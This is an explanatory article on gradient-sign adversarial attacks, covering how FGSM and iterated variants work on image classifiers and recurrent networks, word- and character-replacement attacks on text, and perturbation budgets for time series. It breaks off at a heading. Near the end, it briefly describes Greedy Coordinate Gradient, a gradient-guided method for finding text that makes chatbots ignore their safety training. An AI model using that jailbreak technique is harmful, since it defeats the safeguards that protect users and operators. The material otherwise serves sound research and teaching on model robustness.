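# Gradient-sign attacks on recurrent neural networks, and how they differ from attacks on image classifiers

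## What are a gradient-sign attack and a recurrent network?

A gradient-sign attack makes a neural network give a wrong answer by changing its input very slightly. For each number in the input, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moves it in that direction, using the same small amount for every number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. A recurrent neural network takes its input as a sequence, such as the words of a review or the readings of a sensor, and keeps a running memory of what came before. The attack works on both kinds of network, but its mathematics is easiest to follow on images.

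### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input; for a picture, these are pixel brightness values. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that the same perturbation can fool a second network that was trained differently.

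Attacks differ in what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a label the attacker chose beforehand. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, the numbers set by training, whereas a black-box attacker lacks that access. Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the white-box assumption is realistic, because an outsider can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the real target. The basic gradient-sign attack is white-box because the attacker needs the weights to compute the derivatives it uses.

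"Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses three. Take an input of three numbers and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0):

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L0 norm is the count of numbers that changed at all, here 2.

The attacker's budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is a limit on one of these norms. The choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change all three numbers by up to 0.1 each. An L2 limit of 0.1 applies to the combined change, so the attacker can change one number by 0.1 or all three by about 0.058 each. An L0 limit of 1 lets the attacker change only one number, but by any amount. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

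### Deriving the one-step attack

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network's answer for input x gets further from the correct label y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss. This requires the input gradient g, which holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives in training, also computes g in a single pass.

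If the perturbation η is small, the loss changes almost as a straight line would:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. Because the limit applies to each number separately, the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. That gives the attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

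x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Suppose the input gradient is (0.5, −2, 0.1) and ε is 0.1. The perturbation is then (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.26. The third input number changes by as much as the second, although its gradient is only one-twentieth as large. An L-infinity limit applies to each number separately, so changing the third number less would not allow a larger change to the others.

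In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y in the formula with the wrong label they want the network to predict, and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This pushes the network's output toward that label.

Under an L2 budget, changing one input more leaves less of the budget for the others, and the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε: η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. With the same gradient and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is roughly (0.024, −0.097, 0.005), so nearly all of the change is to the input with the largest gradient. The predicted rise is about 0.21. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this version "Fast Gradient L2".

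### Why many tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that changes too small to see should matter to a network that otherwise works well. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The perturbation that raises the unit's output most is ε · sign(w), where w is the list of weights. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the output shifts by

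ε × m × n.

The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, but the shift in the output grows with n. With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output moves by 10. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.1, a hundred times smaller. This is why networks that tolerate random noise can still fail against a perturbation of the same size with the right signs.

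The argument depends on weights not shrinking too fast as the number of inputs, n, grows. If m fell in proportion to 1/n, the shift would stay constant. Common initialisation schemes start weights at a size proportional to 1/√n, so the shift still grows with √n.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the one-step attack is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Deep networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation there. The researchers hypothesized that the approximation is good because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier.

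The evidence on that hypothesis is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks that are linear within each of many small regions of input space. An input and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation. The result counts against the strict claim that the network is linear all the way to the adversarial example, but the slopes on either side of a boundary may be similar, in which case the one-step attack would still point in the right direction. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for one step to land close to what a many-step attack finds, while at larger budgets the successful perturbations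 line up less and less with the original gradient.

In early tests on images with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a type then near the state of the art) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of this kind misclassified about 1% of the unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store.

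### Repeating the step

Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest or most damaging perturbation. The obvious refinement is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each, so that the attack can follow the loss where it curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call this the basic iterative method:

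x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the clipping pulls each value back whenever it has strayed outside the budget. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 255,

Clip(x′) = min( 255, x + ε, max( 0, x − ε, x′ ) ).

With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 3 must stay between 0 and 11, since no pixel can go below zero. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8. The method has changed little since. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for attacks on time series, but leaves out the limits of 0 and 255 and sets the step size to at least ε divided by the number of steps, because smaller steps could never change a value by the full ε.

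Kurakin and colleagues compared the one-step and iterated attacks on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which span 1,000 categories. At the smallest budget they tried, 2 out of 255, the one-step attack halved the share of images whose top label was correct. Raising the budget to 32 reduced that share only slightly further, and larger budgets began to destroy the picture for humans too. The iterated attack reduced accuracy more at every budget below about 48.

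Mądry and colleagues start the iteration from a random point inside the budget, a version known as projected gradient descent (PGD). They ran FGSM and PGD on a network they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and the budget was 8 out of 255. The network classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points, so a high score against the one-step attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

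### Where image robustness stands now

Most researchers now measure image robustness with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks, and compare models on the leaderboard of *RobustBench*, a public benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's 186 hardened models. The best one on CIFAR-10, at the same budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the best figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. Robustness has improved greatly since 2017, especially given that AutoAttack is a tougher test than twenty steps of PGD, but under attack the best models still misclassify roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and well over a third of ImageNet images.

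The leaderboard also had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel counted. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues still used models of that generation in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* in November 2026. The strongest of their four models scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

Hardened classifiers tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. The two leaders trail the best unhardened classifiers by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, though part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel compared hardened ImageNet models with unhardened ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. A model that is robust within a norm budget also does not necessarily see as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of hardened classifiers disagreed and asked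 60 people to choose between the two labels. A classifier's answers on the images built to set it against another matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other people matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

Newer kinds of systems are also vulnerable. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes experiments that fooled several models that take both pictures and text, using gradients from only the image-processing part.

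### Recurrent networks

The image classifiers above are feed-forward networks: they take the whole picture at once, and the numbers pass through the layers in one direction. A recurrent network takes its input in steps x₁, x₂, …, x_T. At each step it updates a hidden state h, a vector of numbers that serves as its memory. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the update as

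h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t).

The function f has the same weights at every step, so one network can process sequences of any length. (Drawing the repeated steps out as a chain of layers is called unrolling.) Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a single neuron:

h_t = tanh( w_in · x_t + w · h_{t−1} + b )

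The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With w_in = 1, w = 0.5, b = 0 and an initial state of 0, the input sequence (1, 0, 0) produces the states 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. The first input still affects the final state, but its effect shrinks at each step. The sequence (0, 0, 1) contains the same three numbers but ends in the state 0.76, so the final state depends on the order of the inputs and how long ago each one arrived.

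Simple networks like this one are hard to train on long sequences, because the derivatives that link late errors to early inputs tend to shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, tackles this with a separate memory cell c and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. In the form now usual,

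c_t = (forget gate) × c_{t−1} + (input gate) × (new content)
h_t = (output gate) × tanh(c_t).

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes to the hidden state. While the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the cell's contents barely change. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the LSTM among the architectures deliberately designed to be close to linear.

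Cho and colleagues proposed a simpler unit, now known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell and only two gates:

h_t = z × h_{t−1} + (1 − z) × (new content)

The update gate z sets how much of the old state to keep. If z stays at 0.9, about 35% of a stored value remains after ten steps; at 0.99, about 90% does. The reset gate controls how much the old state contributes to the new content. When it is close to 0, the network computes that content from the current input alone. Each element of the hidden state has its own pair of gates, so some elements can track the last few steps while others keep information from much earlier. In preliminary experiments, Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results from a plain tanh unit without gates.

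Recurrent networks also differ in when they produce outputs. Papernot and colleagues call a network categorical if it gives one output for the whole sequence. Theirs classified film reviews, about 71 words long on average, as positive or negative. It ran an LSTM over the words and averaged the LSTM's outputs across all steps to classify the review. A sequential network gives an output at every step. For example, a language model predicts each next word from the words so far. A categorical network's loss compares one output with one label, while a sequential network's loss usually adds up the errors from all the steps. An early input to a sequential network can therefore affect many terms of the loss, while the last input affects only one.

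## How is the attack computed when the network has a memory?

The gradient-sign formula is the same for a recurrent network as for an image classifier, but in a recurrent network each input affects the loss through a chain of hidden states. The input at step i changes the hidden state at that step, which changes the next one, and so on until the network gives its answer. The attacker has to compute the combined effect of these changes on the loss for each input.

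### Unrolling the network

Diagrams of recurrent networks usually show a loop from the hidden layer back to itself. Unrolling replaces the loop with a chain of layers, so a network that reads 50 words becomes a feed-forward network 50 layers deep. The unrolled network computes the same outputs as the original, so its gradients are exact. During training, the computer runs the unrolled network forward over the whole sequence, then applies ordinary backpropagation from the last layer to the first, as *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* describes (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016).

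Consider a network whose state is a vector:

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

W holds the recurrent weights and U the input weights. Suppose the network computes a score s from its last state, h_T. The chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the input at step i:

∂s/∂x_i = (∂s/∂h_T) · J_T · J_{T−1} · … · J_{i+1} · D_i U

The rightmost factor, D_i U, converts a change in the input at step i into a change in h_i. Each state Jacobian J_t then converts a change in h_{t−1} into a change in h_t, and ∂s/∂h_T converts the change in the final state into a change in the score. For this network J_t = D_t W, where D_t is a diagonal matrix whose entries, 1 − h_t², are the slopes of tanh at step t. The number of state Jacobians in the product ranges from zero for the last input to T − 1 for the first.

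The attacker does not need to multiply out each product separately. Let δ_t stand for the gradient of the score with respect to h_t. Starting from δ_T = ∂s/∂h_T, the computer works backwards with

δ_{t−1} = J_tᵀ δ_t

and reads off the input gradient at each step as (D_t U)ᵀ δ_t. One backward sweep therefore gives the gradients for all T inputs. If the loss also depends directly on earlier states, as it does when the network gives an output at every step, each step adds a term of its own:

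δ_{t−1} = J_tᵀ δ_t + (direct effect of h_{t−1} on the loss)

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in this general form for training. An attack uses the same backward sweep to compute derivatives for the inputs. According to Gruslys and colleagues, a backward step in training usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward step, because it computes derivatives for the weights as well as the data. An attacker doesn't need the weights' derivatives and can skip that half of the work.

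Gates change only the entries of the Jacobian. For a GRU, the Jacobian is a diagonal matrix holding the fraction of the old state that each element keeps, plus other terms because the gates and the new content also depend on the previous state. An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, the memory cell and the hidden state, so its Jacobian has four blocks. Standard software does these calculations automatically.

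### A three-step example

Take a network with a single state value, a recurrent weight of 0.5 and an input weight of 1:

h_t = tanh(0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t), with h₀ = 0

The score is the final state h₃, and the network answers "positive" if the score is above zero. For the inputs 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, the forward and backward passes give these values:

| Step | Input | State | Slope of tanh | Gradient of the score |
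|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.856 | 0.196 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.010 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The score is 0.287, so the answer is "positive". The gradient at step 3 is the slope at that step, 0.918. The gradient at step 2 also includes the recurrent weight, 0.5, and is 0.918 × 0.5 × 1.000 = 0.459. The gradient at step 1 includes that weight twice and is 0.918 × 0.5 × 1.000 × 0.5 × 0.856 = 0.196. A direct test confirms this last figure, since raising the first input from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the score from 0.2867 to 0.2887, or about 0.2 per unit of input.

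All three gradients are positive, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 at each step lowers every input by 0.2. The inputs become 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, the states become 0.197, −0.293 and −0.046, and the answer flips to "negative". The straight-line approximation predicts a score of 0.287 − 0.2 × (0.196 + 0.459 + 0.918) = −0.028, slightly above the actual score of −0.046. The flip depends on the changes to the earlier inputs, which the network's memory carries forward. If the attacker lowers only the last input by 0.2, the score falls to 0.095 and the answer stays "positive".

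With a recurrent weight of −0.5 and the same inputs, the score is 0.451 and the gradients are 0.147, −0.343 and 0.797. Each step back through the memory now reverses the gradient's sign, so the attacker lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third. With a budget of 0.2, this alternating perturbation reduces the score to 0.148, whereas lowering all three inputs by 0.2 reduces it only to 0.319. A budget of 0.3 lets the alternating attack change the network's answer. A rapidly alternating perturbation can thus come from the network's recurrent weights, even when nothing in the signal alternates. In a network with hundreds of state values, the Jacobians are matrices and the pattern of signs is rarely so regular.

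How the network computes its score also affects the gradients. Suppose the recurrent weight is 0.5 again, but the score is the average of the three states instead of the last state alone. The gradients become 0.493, 0.486 and 0.306. The earliest input now has the largest effect because it contributes to all three states. The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked averages over its steps in this way.

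### Does recurrence prevent differentiation?

Papernot and colleagues made the general case for gradient attacks on recurrent networks in 2016. They observed that a loop in the computation prevents direct use of the chain rule, and that unrolling the network removes the loop. FGSM then works if the loss is differentiable and the inputs take continuous values. They also cited earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had already used FGSM against one model with recurrent connections. That model, a kind of deep Boltzmann machine, took only fixed-size inputs.

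Some later work still presents recurrence as an obstacle to computing gradients and plays down unrolling as a remedy. In *TSFool* (2022, revised 2024), Wang, Du and colleagues propose an attack on recurrent networks that classify time series. They motivate it by claiming that the cyclical computation of these networks "prevents direct model differentiation", and that most of the gradient information is therefore no longer directly available through the chain rule. They mention unrolling, but object that nobody can guarantee its efficiency on the long series common in practice.

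Wang, Du and colleagues' own experiments show that the gradient is available. As benchmarks for TSFool, they ran FGSM, PGD and four other white-box attacks from a public software library against LSTMs. The library could not have run these attacks without differentiating the LSTMs. Averaged over ten datasets, FGSM took 0.0018 seconds per series and TSFool took 0.0230, about thirteen times as long. PGD, which repeats the backward sweep, took 0.1327 seconds. They also report that TSFool succeeds more often than FGSM, but a lower success rate would not mean that FGSM's gradient was missing.

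Other researchers compute these gradients routinely. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD to an LSTM that looks for anomalies in electricity use, using the image formula with a daily load profile in place of the image. Baronov and colleagues also run their baseline gradient attacks on recurrent networks. They criticize gradient attacks for the computation that repeated backpropagation requires, but this criticism also applies to attacks on feed-forward networks.

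The objection is therefore defensible only as a point about memory and time. The backward sweep needs the internal values from every step of the forward pass, so in the standard method memory grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Time grows too, and a computer cannot simply process all the steps at once because each depends on the one before it. Ten iterations of PGD on a series of 1,000 steps require ten forward and ten backward sweeps, or 20,000 sequential steps. They need no more memory than one iteration, since each can reuse the same space.

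Gruslys and colleagues show how to save memory by recomputing some of the network's states instead of storing them. At one extreme, the computer stores only the inputs and reruns the network from the beginning whenever it needs an earlier state. For a sequence of T steps, that takes T(T + 1)/2 forward steps, or 500,500 when T is 1,000. An earlier method divides the sequence into about √T segments, stores the state at each boundary, and recomputes one segment at a time. For 1,000 steps, this means about 32 segments of about 32 steps each, and it adds roughly one forward pass. Gruslys and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the fastest schedule for any given amount of memory. They calculate that, for a sequence of 1,000 steps, their method uses 95% less memory than the standard method, not counting the inputs, and takes a third more time.

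The sequential waiting can also be avoided. Danieli and colleagues at Apple point out that the backward sweep is linear in δ even when the network is not. The computer can therefore combine neighbouring Jacobians in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂ T rounds, or ten rounds for 1,000 steps. The forward pass is harder because it is nonlinear. They treat all the states as unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear approximations. Three iterations were enough for the networks they studied. They report speedups of up to 665 times over a simple sequential implementation. They also trained variants of the LSTM and GRU with 7 billion parameters, whose language-modelling performance was comparable to that of Transformers of similar size.

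An attacker cannot apply this speedup to every existing recurrent network. Multiplying two full Jacobians takes work proportional to the cube of the state size, so Danieli and colleagues redesigned the LSTM and GRU to give them simpler Jacobians. The sequential sweep is still the better choice for a conventional LSTM with a large state. Even so, their results are evidence against the claim that backpropagation through a recurrent network cannot scale, since training at that size requires the same sweep as an attack.

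### Changing one step of an output sequence

FGSM raises a single loss. An attacker may want something more specific, such as changing a forecast for Thursday while leaving the other days alone. For this, Papernot and colleagues adapted a method that they had introduced for image classifiers. It uses the Jacobian of the whole model, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of an input step i and an output step j:

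J_f[i, j] = ∂y_j / ∂x_i

This table links inputs to outputs, whereas the state Jacobian links one hidden state to the next. In a network that reads in one direction, every entry with i later than j is zero, because an input cannot affect an earlier output.

The attacker starts from a target output sequence y* and looks for the smallest perturbation that brings the model's output within a chosen distance of it. To change output step j, they look for inputs with large entries in column j of J_f and small entries in the other columns, since changing these inputs moves step j and has little effect on the other steps. They then push each of those inputs in the direction sign(J_f[i, j]) × sign(y*_j). This rule is flawed as written because it uses the sign of the target instead of the sign of the target minus the current output. If the output is 0.5 and the target is 0.2, the rule pushes the output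 up, away from the target.

Papernot and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small recurrent network without gates. The network learned from 100 pairs of synthetic sequences, each ten steps long, with five values per input step and three per output step. They drew the values at random and then altered them so that certain outputs depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In their example, the attacker wanted to change one value at output step 5 and another at output step 8. Large changes to just two of the fifty input values, one at step 4 and one at step 6, achieved both. Those positions fit the one-step and two-step delays built into the data. The experiment illustrates the idea but gives little evidence of how reliably it works, because they left the quantitative evaluation to future work.

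### Why words do not fit the budget

Text does not meet the second condition for FGSM, that the inputs take continuous values. A network cannot multiply a word by a weight, so it first looks up the word's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table that has one entry for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient with respect to the embedding is easy to compute, but the attacker can submit only words, and almost no point in the embedding space is the embedding of a word.

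The film-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, plus one special entry for all others, and each embedding had 128 numbers. A gradient-sign step moves each number up or down, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible directions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but the attacker can move only to the embedding of another entry in the vocabulary. If the directions from one word to the others were random, the best of 10,000 candidates would match the desired sign in about 85 of the 128 positions, compared with 64 for a typical candidate. The attacker also can't choose the size of the change, as an image attacker can by setting ε = 0.01, because it is fixed by the distance between the old word and the new one. The natural limit for text is therefore the number of words changed, an L0 limit, and a small value of ε has no direct equivalent.

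One workaround is to take the FGSM step anyway and then replace each perturbed embedding with the nearest real word, but the result depends on the size of the step. In 128 dimensions, a step of ε in every coordinate has a length of about 11.3ε. If that is less than half the distance to the closest other word, the search returns the original word. If the step is much larger, nearly every word may change at once. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticizes an earlier nearest-word attack for this second problem, since the attack treats all words as equally vulnerable and produces "word-salad outputs".

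Experiments confirm the difficulty. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), FGSM changed the label of a description of a motorcycle from "means of transportation" to "company", but made the text unreadable. In *TextBugger* (2018), FGSM with a nearest-word search fooled an LSTM that classifies film reviews on 25.0% of short reviews, which averaged 32 words, and 31.5% of longer ones, which averaged 216. TextBugger's own attack uses the gradient only to find the important words. It then tries several small edits on each, such as swapping two letters or substituting a similar word, and keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most. This attack succeeded on 80.2% of the short reviews and 86.7% of the longer ones, while changing 10.2% and 6.9% of the words. Modifying words at random succeeded less than 2% of the time. The gradient evidently carries useful information about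 text, much of which the nearest-word method does not use.

*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that perturbed embeddings typically do not correspond to words. Researchers can avoid this problem if they use the embeddings only to train a model, because training does not require them to correspond to words.

### Papernot and colleagues' word-replacement attack

Papernot and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing only among real words from the start. Their algorithm repeats four steps until the classifier changes its answer:

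1. Select a word in the review. (The paper does not say how.)
2. Compute the gradient of the current class's output with respect to that word's embedding, and keep only the signs. They use the outputs before the final conversion to probabilities, because the gradients are numerically more stable there.
3. Search the vocabulary for the word whose difference from the original comes closest to the sign pattern that would lower the current class.
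4. Make the replacement.

This is a gradient-sign attack that uses the nearest available sign pattern instead of the ideal one. With only two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, so the attacker does not need to choose a target.

The classifier was an LSTM trained on a little over 2,000 film reviews. It correctly classified all of its training reviews and 78.21% of 500 test reviews. The attack made it misclassify every one of 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. In one case, replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to make the classifier label the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive.

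The average of 9.18 changed words is more informative than the 100% error rate, because the algorithm can change any number of words and stops only when the label flips. Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on reviews from the training set, which the model had largely memorised, as the gap between its 100% training accuracy and 78.21% test accuracy shows. They report no attack result for the test reviews. The algorithm also doesn't require the new text to be grammatical or to keep its meaning. If a replacement makes a negative review more positive, a change of label may be partly correct. Papernot and colleagues called the work a preliminary validation and left grammar and meaning as problems for future research. The experiment does show that the gradient of an LSTM can guide an attack on discrete inputs.

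### What replaced the sign-matching rule

Matching signs ignores both the size of the gradient and the length of the jump between words. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the gradient of the loss at some word is (2, −0.1). Replacing it with word A would change the embedding by (0.1, −0.1), which matches both signs, and the predicted rise in the loss is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21. Word B would change it by (1, 0.3), which matches only one sign, but the predicted rise is 2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.97. The sign rule selects A, although the predicted rise for B is more than nine times as large. For images the sign rule is optimal because every coordinate can move by the full ε in either direction. An attacker who has to choose from a list of words does better by estimating the effect of each one.

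Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do exactly that. They represent each character or word as a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every symbol in the vocabulary, where the current symbol has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b moves the 1 from one position to the other, so the estimated change in the loss is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

When the one-hot vector selects an embedding, this equals g · (e_b − e_a), as in the example above, where g is the gradient with respect to the embedding and e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every possible replacement at every position. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single replacements, and an attacker without gradients would have to run the model on each. HotFlip uses beam search to find combinations of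 changes, keeping several of the most promising altered texts at each stage and extending them all.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a partly recurrent network that sorted news stories into four topics. It read characters through a convolutional layer and passed the result to a two-layer LSTM. When the attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, successful attacks changed 4.18% on average. In a separate test on the full test set, using only character replacements, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

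Replacing words proved harder than changing characters, because a new word often changes the meaning of a text, which a misspelling usually doesn't do. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried a word-level version on a convolutional sentiment classifier. They required each new word to be close to the old one in embedding space and to have the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two replacements per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the texts that the model had classified correctly.

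A direct comparison with the 2016 rule came from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*. Their attack, FGPM, restricts replacements to synonyms, scores each by the same product g · (e_b − e_a), makes the best replacement in the whole text, and then recomputes the gradient. It may change up to a quarter of the words. For a fair comparison, they restricted Papernot and colleagues' rule to the same synonyms. These are the accuracies of a three-layer LSTM on 200 texts from each of three topic-classification datasets:

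| Dataset | No attack | Sign-matching rule | FGPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 90.5% | 61.5% | 31.0% |
| DBPedia | 99.0% | 77.0% | 45.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 72.5% | 43.0% | 17.0% |

The sign-matching rule was also slower, despite using gradients, because it needed many more replacements. On AG's News, it took 1,676 seconds to attack the 200 texts, while FGPM took 29. Across all the models and datasets, FGPM was about 78 times faster on average. A genetic algorithm that queries the model without using gradients did slightly more damage to the AG's News LSTM, reducing its accuracy to 26.5%, but took about 13 hours. The comparison shows that the sign-matching rule makes poor use of the gradient when replacements have to preserve meaning. It does not measure the full strength of the original rule, which could choose any word in the vocabulary.

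Much of the work on attacking text classifiers has since moved to methods that need no gradients. *destroR* (2025) names the black-box attacks TextFooler and BAE as the standard baselines for word substitution. TextFooler ranks words by importance and replaces them with synonyms, while BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the context.

Gradient-guided replacement is still used, mostly against Transformers. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) trace Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training, back to HotFlip. The method uses the one-hot gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a random batch of them, and keeps the one that works best. The extra runs correct for the main weakness of the gradient estimate, which becomes less reliable as the distance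 between the original word and its replacement grows.

Kalikman and colleagues used a similar search to make English texts harder for machines to translate. Following the gradient of translation difficulty alone produced nonsense, so they added a measure of grammatical acceptability to the objective and used beam search to explore alternatives. In tests with 200 texts, five target languages and three translation models, an automatic score of translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Paraphrasing the texts lowered it to 0.88. Human readers found the altered texts somewhat less natural than those from simpler methods, but still reasonably grammatical.

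## What does a budget mean when the input is spread over time?

Sensor readings and sound recordings consist of continuous values, so an attacker can change them by a small ε, just as with pixels. For a sequence, the limit on these changes can apply to each moment or to the sequence as a whole, and the two allow very different perturbations. Researchers usually justify a limit by saying that people will not notice changes below it, but a small norm does not reliably ensure this for sequences.

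### Limits per step, per sequence and on the number of steps

Let η_t be the change at step t of a sequence with one channel. Three limits are common:

- A per-step budget requires |η_t| ≤ ε at every step. This is the L-infinity limit that the gradient-sign attack uses.
- A whole-sequence budget limits the combined change, usually by its L2 norm: √(η₁² + … + η_T²) ≤ R.
- A limit on the number of changed steps is an L0 limit. Because it allows changes of any size, it needs a second limit on how large each one can be.

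On a sequence of 100 steps with ε = 0.1, a gradient-sign attack moves every value by 0.1, so the perturbation has an L2 size of 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. An attacker with a whole-sequence L2 budget of 1.0 could make the same change, but could also move four steps by 0.5 each, or a single step by 1.0, ten times the per-step limit. The whole-sequence attacker can therefore always do at least as much damage, even though both budgets allow the same maximum L2 size.

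The three-step network from the previous section had a score of 0.287. Lowering all three inputs by 0.2 flipped its answer, but lowering only the last input by 0.2 did not. The change to all three inputs has an L2 size of 0.2 × √3, or about 0.346. If the attacker instead lowers only the last input by that whole amount, the score falls to −0.051 and the answer flips. In general, the best way to divide an L2 budget across steps depends on how strongly each step affects the answer, and so on the network's memory.

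Sequence length also matters, because the L2 size of a sign perturbation grows with √T. A six-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 96,000 values, so a sign perturbation with ε = 0.02 has an L2 size of about 6.2. If the values lie between 0 and 1, a whole-sequence attacker with that L2 budget could instead move 38 consecutive samples across the entire range, producing a loud click of about 2.4 milliseconds rather than a faint hiss.

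### Scaling the channels

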